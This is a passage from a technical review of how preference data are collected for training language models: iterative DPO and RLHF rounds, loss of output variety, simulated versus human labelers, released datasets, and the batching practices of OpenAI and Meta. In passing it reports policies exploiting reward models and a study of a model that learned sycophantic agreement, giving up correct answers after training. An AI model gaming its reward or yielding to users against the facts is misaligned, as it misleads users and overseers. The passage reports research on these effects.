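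Wolf and colleagues tried training the later reward models on all the data so far, on only the latest round, or on a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one round. In each case, the fourth-round policy stayed above zero even at high divergence. Two of these fourth-round reward models were trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first reward model, so a larger training set cannot explain their better results. The improvement came from newer answers, as in Anthropic's size-matched comparison, although the team still needed the earlier labels to produce the policies that generated those answers.

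Using all the data worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this meant using 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The experiment did not test 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, so part of the advantage may come from having more labels of any kind.

The team also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the small reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the latest one. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score helped considerably, and by the fourth round both methods did nearly as well as pooling all the data. These methods run several reward models during training, whereas pooling the data only lengthens the training of one reward model.

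Results depended heavily on which model each round of training started from. Restarting from the original model every time, as Anthropic did, was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. Its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, while an otherwise identical setup that restarted each time kept improving. Continued training also made the policy's answers less varied, which left the new reward model with less to select from. Starting from a blend of the last policy and the model it had started from gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

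Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average scores of the reward model and the judge moved closer together with each round, but the spreads of their scores still diverged once the policy had moved far enough. The results favor a few rounds over one, but they don't establish that three are enough for a larger model, which can find more ways to exploit a reward model but can also learn from a better reward model.

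DPO can also carry errors between rounds through its reference policy, since many iterative versions use the last round's policy as the reference in the next round's loss. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy labels have distorted that policy, the distortion becomes part of the next objective and can grow. Keeping the original reference avoids this but is not always better. When *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* kept the reference fixed during online DPO on math problems, answers sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell. A program checked those answers, so there was no reward model to exploit and less reason to stay close to the original policy.

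More rounds can also strengthen a judge's existing bias. *AIPO* (2024) split a fixed number of pairs across different numbers of rounds. Using more rounds with fewer pairs each made training more stable and raised the best result, but it also made answers much longer, because the judge's preference for length was applied more times. New labels correct a reward model only where it differs from the labeler. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness tests, policies trained with the weak DeBERTa judge often won more than 90% of the comparisons it scored, while some lost over ten points on standard benchmarks.

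### Loss of variety

A policy that learns from its own answers can make its next dataset less varied. As some answers become more likely, they appear in more of the new comparisons, and training then makes them even more likely. Each label also becomes less useful, because the reward model learns almost nothing from a choice between two nearly identical answers.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, measured this with a simple task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and rewarded it only for using the correct format, so the reward did not favor any particular answer. Among the valid results of 10,000 attempts, the share of distinct values, averaged over the three attributes, was 24.1% for the starting model, 20.4% after offline DPO and 8.5% after online DPO.

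The drop from the starting model is hard to interpret because only 46% of that model's attempts were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. In absolute numbers, the starting model produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, the offline model about 2,000, and the online model about 850. The two trained models can be compared fairly, since over 99% of each model's attempts were valid, and the online model produced less than half as many different values as the offline model. Training on a single prompt probably made the effect unusually strong.

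Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this loss by changing only how they chose pairs. They preferred rare valid answers to common ones, and online training then raised the share of distinct values to 54% with almost no drop in validity. For ordinary prompts, their method selects the answers that a reward model scores highly and uses the most unusual of them as the preferred answer.

Variety also falls over repeated rounds of training on tasks with correct answers. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models over several rounds on the models' own correct and incorrect solutions. With iterative DPO, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62% to 71%. Across the tasks, accuracy generally stopped rising after four or five rounds, while solutions became less varied and models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The researchers labeled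 each solution by whether its answer was right, which leaves less room for variety than a preference between two acceptable replies.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found a similar narrowing within single runs. On math problems, the policy's choice of each next word became much more predictable in every run except offline DPO. Offline DPO may only appear to be an exception, because the team measured predictability on the training answers, which an earlier model had written in that run. The narrowing was milder on chat prompts. Adding a direct reward for unpredictability did not reliably stop the narrowing.

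Some loss of variety is unrelated to online collection. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced two lines of models through their training stages. The Instruct line lost most of its variety during DPO. The Think line had already lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning restored some variety of meaning on most tasks. A team that measures variety only after the last round could therefore blame preference training for a loss that happened before it.

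*DIVE* (2025) proposes two remedies for problems in iterative training: sampling more answers per question, and choosing training pairs from the answers of all earlier rounds. The second resembles Wolf and colleagues' pooling of data. Anthropic's practice of keeping several versions of its model in use served the same purpose.

### What a simulated labeler leaves out

The simulators reproduce human disagreement only as random noise, if at all. DeepMind's judge picks the lower-scoring answer some of the time, and this noise averages out as labels accumulate. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always chooses the answer with the higher average rating. Real disagreement often comes from lasting differences between people. If half the labelers always want a short answer and the other half always want a long one, the combined data look as if everyone were indifferent to length. A change in which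 labelers are working that week could then affect the reward model in the same way as a change in what people want.

DeepMind's simulator doesn't model fatigue, shortcuts, or people taking less care with hard questions. At two minutes per comparison, people would need about 6,700 hours to provide 200,000 labels and about 670 hours to provide 20,000, so choosing pairs carefully might help a human project more than the simulation suggests. It might also help less, because methods that select pairs by uncertainty may give people harder comparisons than random selection would, and people who find every question difficult may start to guess.

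A simulated labeler's standards stay the same from the first label to the last. That makes pooling all earlier data safer in simulation than in a real project, where labelers gain experience and managers rewrite the instructions. An old label may record a preference that the team no longer wants. Keeping old labels did not make Meta's reward models worse, but that evidence covers only a few months and a single product.

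Delay is the most practical difference between simulated and human labelers. DeepMind's online versions update both models after every 64 choices, so 20,000 labels involve about 313 updates. If human labelers took a day to return each batch, the run would last over ten months. At one hour per batch, a million labels would take 21 months of continuous work. A team could keep training while it waits, but the labels would then be for answers from an older policy. Meta's semi-online experiments suggest that using answers a few updates old does little harm, but their judge replied immediately. Of DeepMind's four versions, the periodic one is the closest to what a team with human labelers could run, at least until someone tests a reward model trained on delayed labels.

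Finally, these judges were far larger than the policies they judged. The 7-billion-parameter judge was 17 times the size of Wolf and colleagues' policy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was also much larger than the Gemma model. People who label a current assistant's answers, by contrast, may know less about the subject than the assistant does. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as models improve, and suggest that a model could give the labeler a rationale to check. The labels would then depend partly on how persuasive the model's rationale is, which none of these simulations measured.

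## Released datasets compared with data from the model's own answers

Most teams that publish their full training recipes have neither a crowd of labelers nor a simulator like DeepMind's. They usually begin with preference datasets that others have released. Some then add pairs containing their own model's answers and use an automatic judge to label those pairs. Their ablations, in which they retrain a model with one part of the recipe changed, help show how much those answers add.

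### What a released dataset contains

UltraFeedback, which several of the studies below use, has about 64,000 prompts. As Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLHF Workflow*, four language models from a larger pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4, rather than people, rated the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn the ratings into pairs, developers often average each answer's ratings, take the answer with the highest average as preferred and pick one of the others at random as rejected.

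NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain human judgments. For the first, people rated up to four answers per prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Those ratings yield about 37,000 pairs, compared with 340,000 for UltraFeedback. A later release, HelpSteer3-Preference, covers a range of tasks and languages. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert lists it among the largest recent human preference datasets.

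Open projects rarely buy their own labels, and price is only one reason. Lambert reports that data vendors have limited capacity and favor large customers, and that customers must book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. Standard contracts also often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which defeats the purpose of an open project.

### A reward model in place of the labelers

Dong and colleagues wanted to give open projects an affordable version of batched collection. They trained a reward model on ten public datasets with about 849,000 pairs in total. People had labeled roughly a third of the pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labeled the rest. The reward model then replaced human labelers for three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the team had fine-tuned.

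In each round, the current policy generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Half of the answers were sampled at a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied. The reward model ranked the 16 answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. DPO then trained on the pairs from all rounds so far, always with the original fine-tuned model as the reference. Over three rounds, the policy generated 960,000 answers, from which the team kept at most 60,000 pairs.

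Each round continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time with no visible loss. Wolf and colleagues later found this practice risky, but their reward model changed between rounds, while the reward model in this work stayed fixed. Dong and colleagues call their method online iterative RLHF, though under this report's definitions it is online sampling.

The table shows results on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares answers. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

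| | AlpacaEval 2, % wins | Arena-Hard, % wins | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | 10.2 | 5.6 | – |
| One pass of DPO on a public dataset | 22.5 | 22.4 | – |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Three rounds with a penalty on length | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| Three rounds with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

This was a strong result for 2024, because the new recipe used only public data and still beat Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval. However, the gain of nearly nine points over one-pass training does not isolate the effect of new answers. The one-pass model trained for one epoch on the Nectar dataset, so the two versions also differed in their prompts, judge and amount of training.

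The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the use of multiple rounds. With UltraRM-13B, which favors long answers more strongly, three rounds gave a lower AlpacaEval score than the single pass and only a slightly higher Arena-Hard score. Dong and colleagues noticed more lists, bold text and detail in the answers, and they consider this a key reason for the higher win rates. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the iterative and one-pass models scored within 1.5 points of each other.

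### Own answers in the Tulu and Olmo recipes

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, tests the model's own answers more directly. The team followed UltraFeedback's method with newer models and with GPT-4o as the judge. It also made pairs that it calls on-policy, although only one answer in each pair came from the fine-tuned model about to undergo DPO. The other came from a different model.

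On the same set of prompts, the team compared a dataset of pairs that all included the model's own answers, a fully off-policy dataset with no such pairs, and a combination. Including the model's own answers raised the average benchmark score above that of the off-policy dataset. But the subset listed as on-policy has only 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model wrote its answers once, before DPO began, so this subset is also a static dataset.

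A year later, the same institute trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on preference pairs that contained none of the model's own answers. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and nobody judged the pairs. The same rule of preferring the larger model's answer produced the best DPO model in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison.

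*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a model benefited from the contrast between the two answers but not from imitating the preferred one. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before DPO. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B, which wrote those answers, scored 83.2. DPO on the full pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The team suspects that imitation had stopped helping because the model had already trained on better examples.

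In the recipe's last stage, the model's answers are sampled online and judged by programs or a language model. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 before either stage, 72.7 after DPO alone, 71.9 after the last stage alone, and 74.1 after DPO followed by the last stage. These are single runs, so a gap of a point or less may be noise, but static pairs from other models evidently did not hinder later training on the model's own answers.

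The team first tried to update the older recipe for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, by using a better judge and better models. The resulting data did not improve the model and sometimes made it worse, apparently because all the answers were good and those in each pair differed too little in quality. The team fixed this by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. Answers from uniformly strong models can therefore make a poor preference dataset, and so might several samples from one strong policy.

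The large-over-small rule does not always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applied it to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which averaged 40.2 across seven benchmarks. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised that average by 0.17 points, while the preference mix released for an earlier 1-billion-parameter Olmo model raised it by 3.18.

### Tasks, starting models and stages of training

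*Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* each changed several things at once. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) changed only the source of the answers, keeping the algorithm, the prompts and the number of pairs constant. It compared training on two answers per prompt from a released dataset, on answers from the starting model, and on an equal mix of both sources. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

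| Starting model and dataset | Before DPO | Dataset's answers | Own answers | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

In every row, the two sources scored within a point of each other and the mixture scored highest. The paper's main figure for the mixture's advantage, 6.03 points, equals the average over the two Tulu rows. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.0 points.

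The overall scores were nearly tied, but the results differed by task. On UltraFeedback prompts, Llama's own answers beat the dataset's by 5.7 points on math questions and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small and gaps of three points could easily be noise. The model's own answers therefore showed no clear advantage on open-ended requests, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they were worse.

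To test whether the dataset helped simply by adding variety, Li and Khashabi tried to get the same variety from Llama alone. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and asking Llama for a different answer lowered it to 21.4%. The reward model gave these answers low scores. A pool of different models can supply answers that are both varied and good, which Llama alone did not do in either test. Keeping only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs improved the mixture further.

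The starting model matters too. Sun and colleagues also tested whether variety or quality explained their results with Llama-3 and Zephyr. They trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did and less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. After a first round on UltraFeedback, training on Llama's answers added 8.6 points, far more than a second round on UltraFeedback. Variety seems to matter more than quality in the first round but less later.

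Zephyr's own answers did even better in that second round. But without the length correction, the final win rate was about 37% with either Llama's answers or Zephyr's own. At that stage, good answers from another model may be nearly as useful as the policy's own.

For weak models, static data can give better results than the model's own answers in both rounds of training. Qwen2.5-1.5B started with a win rate of 5.4%. This rose to 9.3% after two rounds on UltraFeedback, to 7.7% after one round on UltraFeedback and then one on its own answers, and to 5.8% after two rounds on its own answers.

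Sun and colleagues propose a quick way to choose between a released dataset and the model's own answers. A judge compares answers from the two sources to the same prompts, and the team trains on whichever source wins more often. With DPO, this picked the better source at 14 of the 15 starting points they tried, though some of the differences were under a point. The exception was Zephyr after one round of training on its own answers. The judge preferred Zephyr's answers more often, but training on UltraFeedback helped more than another round on its own answers.

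Mixing the two sources within a pair has limited benefit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the preferred answers mostly determines the result. If those answers stay fixed and the current policy supplies the rejected ones, DPO does little more than train the model to imitate the preferred answers. *Olmo 3* seems to contradict the first finding, since its team improved their model by making the rejected answers worse. Both findings can hold if preferred answers matter most when a model still has something to learn by imitating them, and the Olmo model apparently had nothing left to learn that way.

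### Who labels the model's own answers

In all these comparisons, a model labeled the policy's own answers. Li and Khashabi used the same 27-billion-parameter reward model to label both kinds of UltraFeedback pair, so their comparison of the answers is fair. But neither these studies nor the controlled tests of online sampling show whether human judgments of the policy's own answers would be worth buying.

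AI labels could bias the results in either direction. Two answers from the same model are often similar, so people might disagree about which is better more than they would when comparing answers from a strong model and a weak one. The model's own answers would then look less useful with human labels. But a reward model may be especially bad at judging small differences between two poems. If so, the weak results for the model's own answers on creative writing could be due to the reward model's errors, and human labels for the same pairs might have been more useful.

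### Strengths of a fixed dataset

Dong and colleagues trained their reward model without buying any labels, using about 273,000 pairs that people had already judged, including comparisons released by Anthropic and votes on Reddit comments.

The answers in a released dataset can become outdated, however. *Tulu 3*'s own mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 for the 70-billion one. The team suspects that the larger model was already better than most of the models that had written UltraFeedback's answers. Writing and judging new answers to the old prompts improved results, but forming every possible pair from the existing four answers to each prompt, which increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, did not. Prompts seem to stay useful longer than answers, and *Olmo 3* still uses thousands of UltraFeedback's prompts.

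A fixed dataset can also contain better answers than the current model could write, which online sampling cannot supply. For example, the Olmo model could learn from the answers of Qwen3 32B, which scored about 13 points higher.

Researchers also need fixed data to compare algorithms fairly. For *Tulu 3*, the team trained the same early checkpoint on UltraFeedback with several methods. The checkpoint averaged 55.7 before preference training. The best run of a length-normalized form of DPO reached 57.3, PPO 55.5, ordinary DPO 55.2 and the related method SimPO 52.9. PPO did not come first even though it generated new answers during training, but the team tried only two settings for it. Other settings of the length-normalized form gave scores as low as 46.8. If each run had also collected its own labels, the team would have struggled to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of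 settings and data.

Once a dataset is public, others can correct it. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, so training on the original dataset may expose a model to the test questions. The Tulu team used a version without those prompts. Dong and colleagues removed about 10% of the public data they used as noisy or meaningless. UltraFeedback's preferred answers are also about a third longer than the rejected ones on average, which can teach a model to be wordy. The Olmo team found the same bias in its own data and limited the length difference between answers in chat pairs to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). This lowered scores on some mathematics benchmarks after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning.

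Reading the pairs does not reveal every problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user objected to a correct answer, Olmo 3 7B gave it up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in wrongly.

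Because the data and training code were public, Blank and colleagues could change parts of the data and rerun this stage. Training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the policy had picked up that difference from answers to unrelated questions. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, so correcting this dataset would mean choosing different models to write the answers.

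## Developers' reports of collecting preferences in rounds

Open projects mostly train on preferences that others collected. A few companies have paid annotators to compare answers from successive versions of a model, and have published accounts of the process. The largest of these projects collected about 1.4 million comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic's 2022 study. But the teams were trying to build the best model they could, so they made whatever changes seemed worthwhile between rounds.

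### Batches and labeler drift at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, and a year later several of them did so. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sent labelers large batches of summaries of Reddit posts and retrained their models on all the labels collected so far. They call this "the offline setting", but later batches included summaries from newer models, so it is batched collection.

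Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from, and they think a simpler and more systematic plan would probably have worked too. They trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons. In about half of these, labelers compared an early supervised model's summary with one written by a person, and in the rest they compared two of that model's summaries. For the second reward model, the team kept all of these comparisons and added more, including 12,779 that involved a newer supervised model and another 1,426 in which labelers saw a summary that the first reward model had scored highest out of eight. Only a small part of the data at that stage therefore covered summaries that a reward model had helped to choose.

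When a project collects preferences over many batches, its labelers can change as well as its model. Existing labelers may slowly change what they look for, and new hires may apply different standards. Stiennon and colleagues call this problem labeler drift. To detect it, they included comparisons between a supervised baseline and human-written summaries in most batches. Neither source changed in response to the new labels, so a shift in how often labelers preferred one to the other would suggest that the labelers had changed. The share stayed roughly constant, within noise.

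Any team that collects in rounds could use this check, although it would miss some kinds of drift. With 400 such comparisons in a batch, for example, chance alone can move the share by about five points, which could hide a smaller real change. The check also doesn't measure how labelers judge features found only in the newer summaries, a weakness that Ziegler and colleagues' benchmark questions shared. Including some pairs from each generation of the model in later batches would cover more of these cases.

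The team also supervised its labelers much more closely than before. Labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post, and 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that researchers could compare labelers. On summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the earlier project, labelers had agreed with researchers much less than researchers agreed with each other. Batching gave the team time for this supervision, but the results don't separate the contributions of batching, better labeler training, and larger models to the improvement.

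### Llama 2's fourteen weekly batches

Meta used batched collection on a much larger scale. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers and rated how much better the preferred one was. The two answers came from different variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures to increase variety. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last.

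About 80% of the comparisons came from the last seven batches, mainly because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones got faster. As a result, most of the labels covered the later models. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, collected most of their labels early. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model, so it evidently did not produce a new one for every batch.

Touvron and colleagues thought it important to collect preferences on the newest chat model's answers before tuning the next one, because they expected the reward model to lose accuracy quickly otherwise. Their reward models became more accurate as they added each week's data, but this made the dataset both larger and newer, so the improvement could have come from either change. Nie and colleagues later tested old reward models on new batches, which provides better evidence that accuracy declines.

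The team started its reward models on public preference datasets and kept those datasets in the mixture after its own labels arrived, because they did no visible harm. The next batch also included answers from both the new chat model and the previous one, so the annotators' choices showed, at no extra cost, whether the new model was better on prompts that neither had trained on.

New rounds could also make the model worse at some tasks. Up to the third RLHF version, the team trained each version only on the best answers sampled from the previous one. The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then began to include the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

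### When both answers are good

As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators rated more pairs of answers "negligibly better" or "unsure", and fewer "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models' improvement, since it is hard to choose between two equally good answers. The trend appeared even though the team was asking annotators to write harder prompts over time, which should have exposed more weaknesses. But the two model variants may also have become more alike, and new annotators may have used the rating scale differently.

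Ratings of this kind give little information about which answer is better. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final reward model predicted the annotator's choice for 80.7% of the pairs rated significantly better, but only 54.7% of those rated negligibly better or unsure. If a single annotator picks the answer most people would prefer at these same rates, a majority vote of five annotators would be right about 95% of the time on the clear pairs, but the near-ties would need about 300 annotators to reach the same accuracy. The true difference may be smaller, because the reward model could be missing preferences that annotators share.

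Other evidence suggests that much of the noise comes from the people making the comparisons. Researchers on the OpenAI summarization project agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, but only about 65% on pairs of varied summaries from a single RLHF policy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference.

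Near-ties are still useful in large numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, so many near-ties with evenly split choices can train a reward model to score two kinds of answer about equally. Hundreds of pairs that share some feature can also reveal a small but consistent preference. But standard training records only which answer won, so a preference that the annotator called negligible counts as much as a strong one.

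Touvron and colleagues tried to use the strength of preference by adding a margin m to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, the margin m was 3 for significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for near-ties. If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This version raised accuracy on significantly better pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, and the overall average rose by only 0.4 points. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished as the data grew.

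Collecting better labels may help more. When the OpenAI team took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, though each comparison cost three times as much. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time, so hard comparisons often have an answer that careful people can reach.

Developers can also give annotators better information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model improved slightly with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers. It improved by 1.1 points when a language model gave annotators notes on what to look for, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading chatbots. Labels made with this much help are no longer purely human judgments, but they may be more informative in late rounds, when the remaining differences are hard to see.

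### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of Llama 2's procedure, with changes that counteract the growing number of near-ties. After each round, the developers made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. As with Llama 2, they drew the two answers from different models, including some trained to specialize in coding or in languages other than English. Some of the labeled answers therefore came from models related to the one being trained.

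Annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. This produces a ranking of three answers (edited, chosen, rejected), so a reward model can learn from three comparisons instead of one. Editing is most useful when both original answers are good, because it creates an answer that is better than either. Editing by hand can also add text to the data that the model would not have written.

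Meta then discarded every pair that annotators had rated only slightly or marginally better. Anthropic had dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences in 2022, but Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels, while less useful than others, still improved their reward model. Scale may explain the difference, since a project with about 65,000 labels has more to lose by discarding some than one with a million. Discarding near-ties also becomes more expensive as the model improves. If they make up half of a late batch, each usable label costs twice as much.

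In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Meta says this is because recent batches contain answers from the best models of the previous rounds, so they are closer to what the current policy writes. Training on answers that the policy has almost stopped writing may change little for users, as in the example based on Tang and colleagues' results.

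Meta gives no reason for keeping the old data in the reward model's training set. A plausible reason is that a record of which answer people preferred stays accurate whichever model wrote the answers. The reward model also had to score a wide range of answers, because the team used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt, and old comparisons may help it give low scores to poor answers that the newest models rarely write.

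In each round, the team started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on data that included the best samples from the latest chat models before applying DPO. This brought the fresh policy closer to the models that had written the answers in the new preference pairs, which may be why comparisons of an advanced model's answers worked here, although Tang and colleagues found them a poor way to train a fresh policy. The team also added a term to the loss to keep the chosen answers probable.

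The Llama 3 team also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The team published no comparison of DPO on the latest batches with DPO on all of them, so the division of data between the two models is an informed choice without a published test at this scale.

### Improvement without a control group

Llama 2's chat models improved from version to version. Meta's own reward models scored them above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators, who used a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in only 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

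Fresh labels were only part of the process that produced these gains. Between the first version and the fifth, Meta collected many more comparisons, hired more annotators, lengthened the conversations and made the prompts harder. It also added PPO to a procedure that had previously only fine-tuned the model on its best samples. Training a second model on 1.4 million comparisons of the first version's answers would have separated the effect of fresh answers from that of more data, but companies with a product to release had little reason to pay for that experiment.

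Several teams worked in rounds, but this is also weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI's two summarization projects shared authors and the Llama 3 team explicitly followed Llama 2. A company that found its second round useless would probably not have published a paper about it. The reports are more reliable on the practical difficulties of working in rounds, which the teams had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

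### Money and time

Developers rarely publish what they pay. An estimate in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, extrapolated from known public contracts, puts the cost of the Llama 2 preference data at $6–10 million, or about $4 to $7 per comparison. At those prices, the first weekly batch would have cost between $24,000 and $39,000, and the last between $1.1 million and $1.8 million. A $500,000 contract, the size Lambert uses as an example, would buy roughly 70,000 to 120,000 comparisons, somewhat more than Stiennon and colleagues collected in their entire project.

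Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that buyers spend millions of dollars on data and waste part of the money, because few teams have time to make full use of what they buy.

Llama 2's 14 batches of preference labels took more than three months to collect, while PPO training for the largest model took 18 to 37 hours, with 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each. Sampling answers and training the reward models added to the computing time. Faster computers would still do little to shorten such a project unless annotators also worked faster or the team hired more of them. Meta has not said how long Llama 3's six rounds took or how many comparisons they produced.

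### What developers disclose now

These detailed accounts are all at least two years old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the useful information in them dated from 2022 and 2023.

| Developer | Fullest account of human preferences | What later documents add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (2022): about 40 contractors, with published instructions | GPT-4: more comparisons, number not given. GPT-5: nothing on how human data are used |
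| Anthropic | The 2022 study of weekly batches | Claude 3 and 4: outside firms manage workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred answers |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023): size of every batch | Llama 3: procedure but no total. Llama 4: a brief mention of human data from vendors |
| Google | Gemini 1 (2023): raters compare answers to train reward models | No number of comparisons or details of filtering |
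| Alibaba | Qwen 2 (2024): annotators rank several answers | Qwen 2.5: labeling criteria. Qwen 3: general aims only |

Anthropic's 2026 system cards still have a short section on crowd workers. In the card for Claude Opus 5, that section and the one on training data together fit on a single page. The card for Claude Fable 5 lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

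Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline in disclosure besides secrecy. Developers now write mostly about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on AI feedback. If the main reason is AI feedback, developers may be disclosing less about human preferences because they collect fewer of them, but the documents don't contain enough information to check this.

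People still judged most of Llama 3's preference data, and the Llama 3 team also relied on human preferences to teach the model to use tools such as search engines. The team's claim that models now produce most of its training data is mostly about who wrote the answers, so claims like this can also mislead readers about the role of human judgment.

People had a much smaller role where a program could check the result. Llama 3's fine-tuning used more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. For about a million of them, the team ran the code against automatically written tests and kept only the conversations that ended with a working solution. Training the largest model on its own code without such checks had not helped and could make it worse. The team also used synthetic data for very long documents because it considered reading so much text impractical for people. Qwen 2 first trained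 with DPO on a fixed preference dataset, then switched to online sampling, where a reward model rather than people chose the best and worst of the new answers.

Companies still pay for human comparisons. Lambert notes that Arena, which runs a public site where people vote between models' answers, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell tests based on such votes to businesses. Those tests are for evaluating models, so Arena's revenue doesn't show how many human comparisons developers still use for training.

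## Trials in products that learn from their users

Companies pay annotators to compare two answers, whereas people using a product usually see one answer and carry on with what they were doing. Their next step, which may be to accept the answer, correct it, ask again or leave, gives a clue to how good it was. Recording this behavior costs very little, and new records always concern the model currently in use, so a company could keep training on them for as long as people use the product. Several companies have trained models this way and tested them on their own users.

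### Choices and behavior

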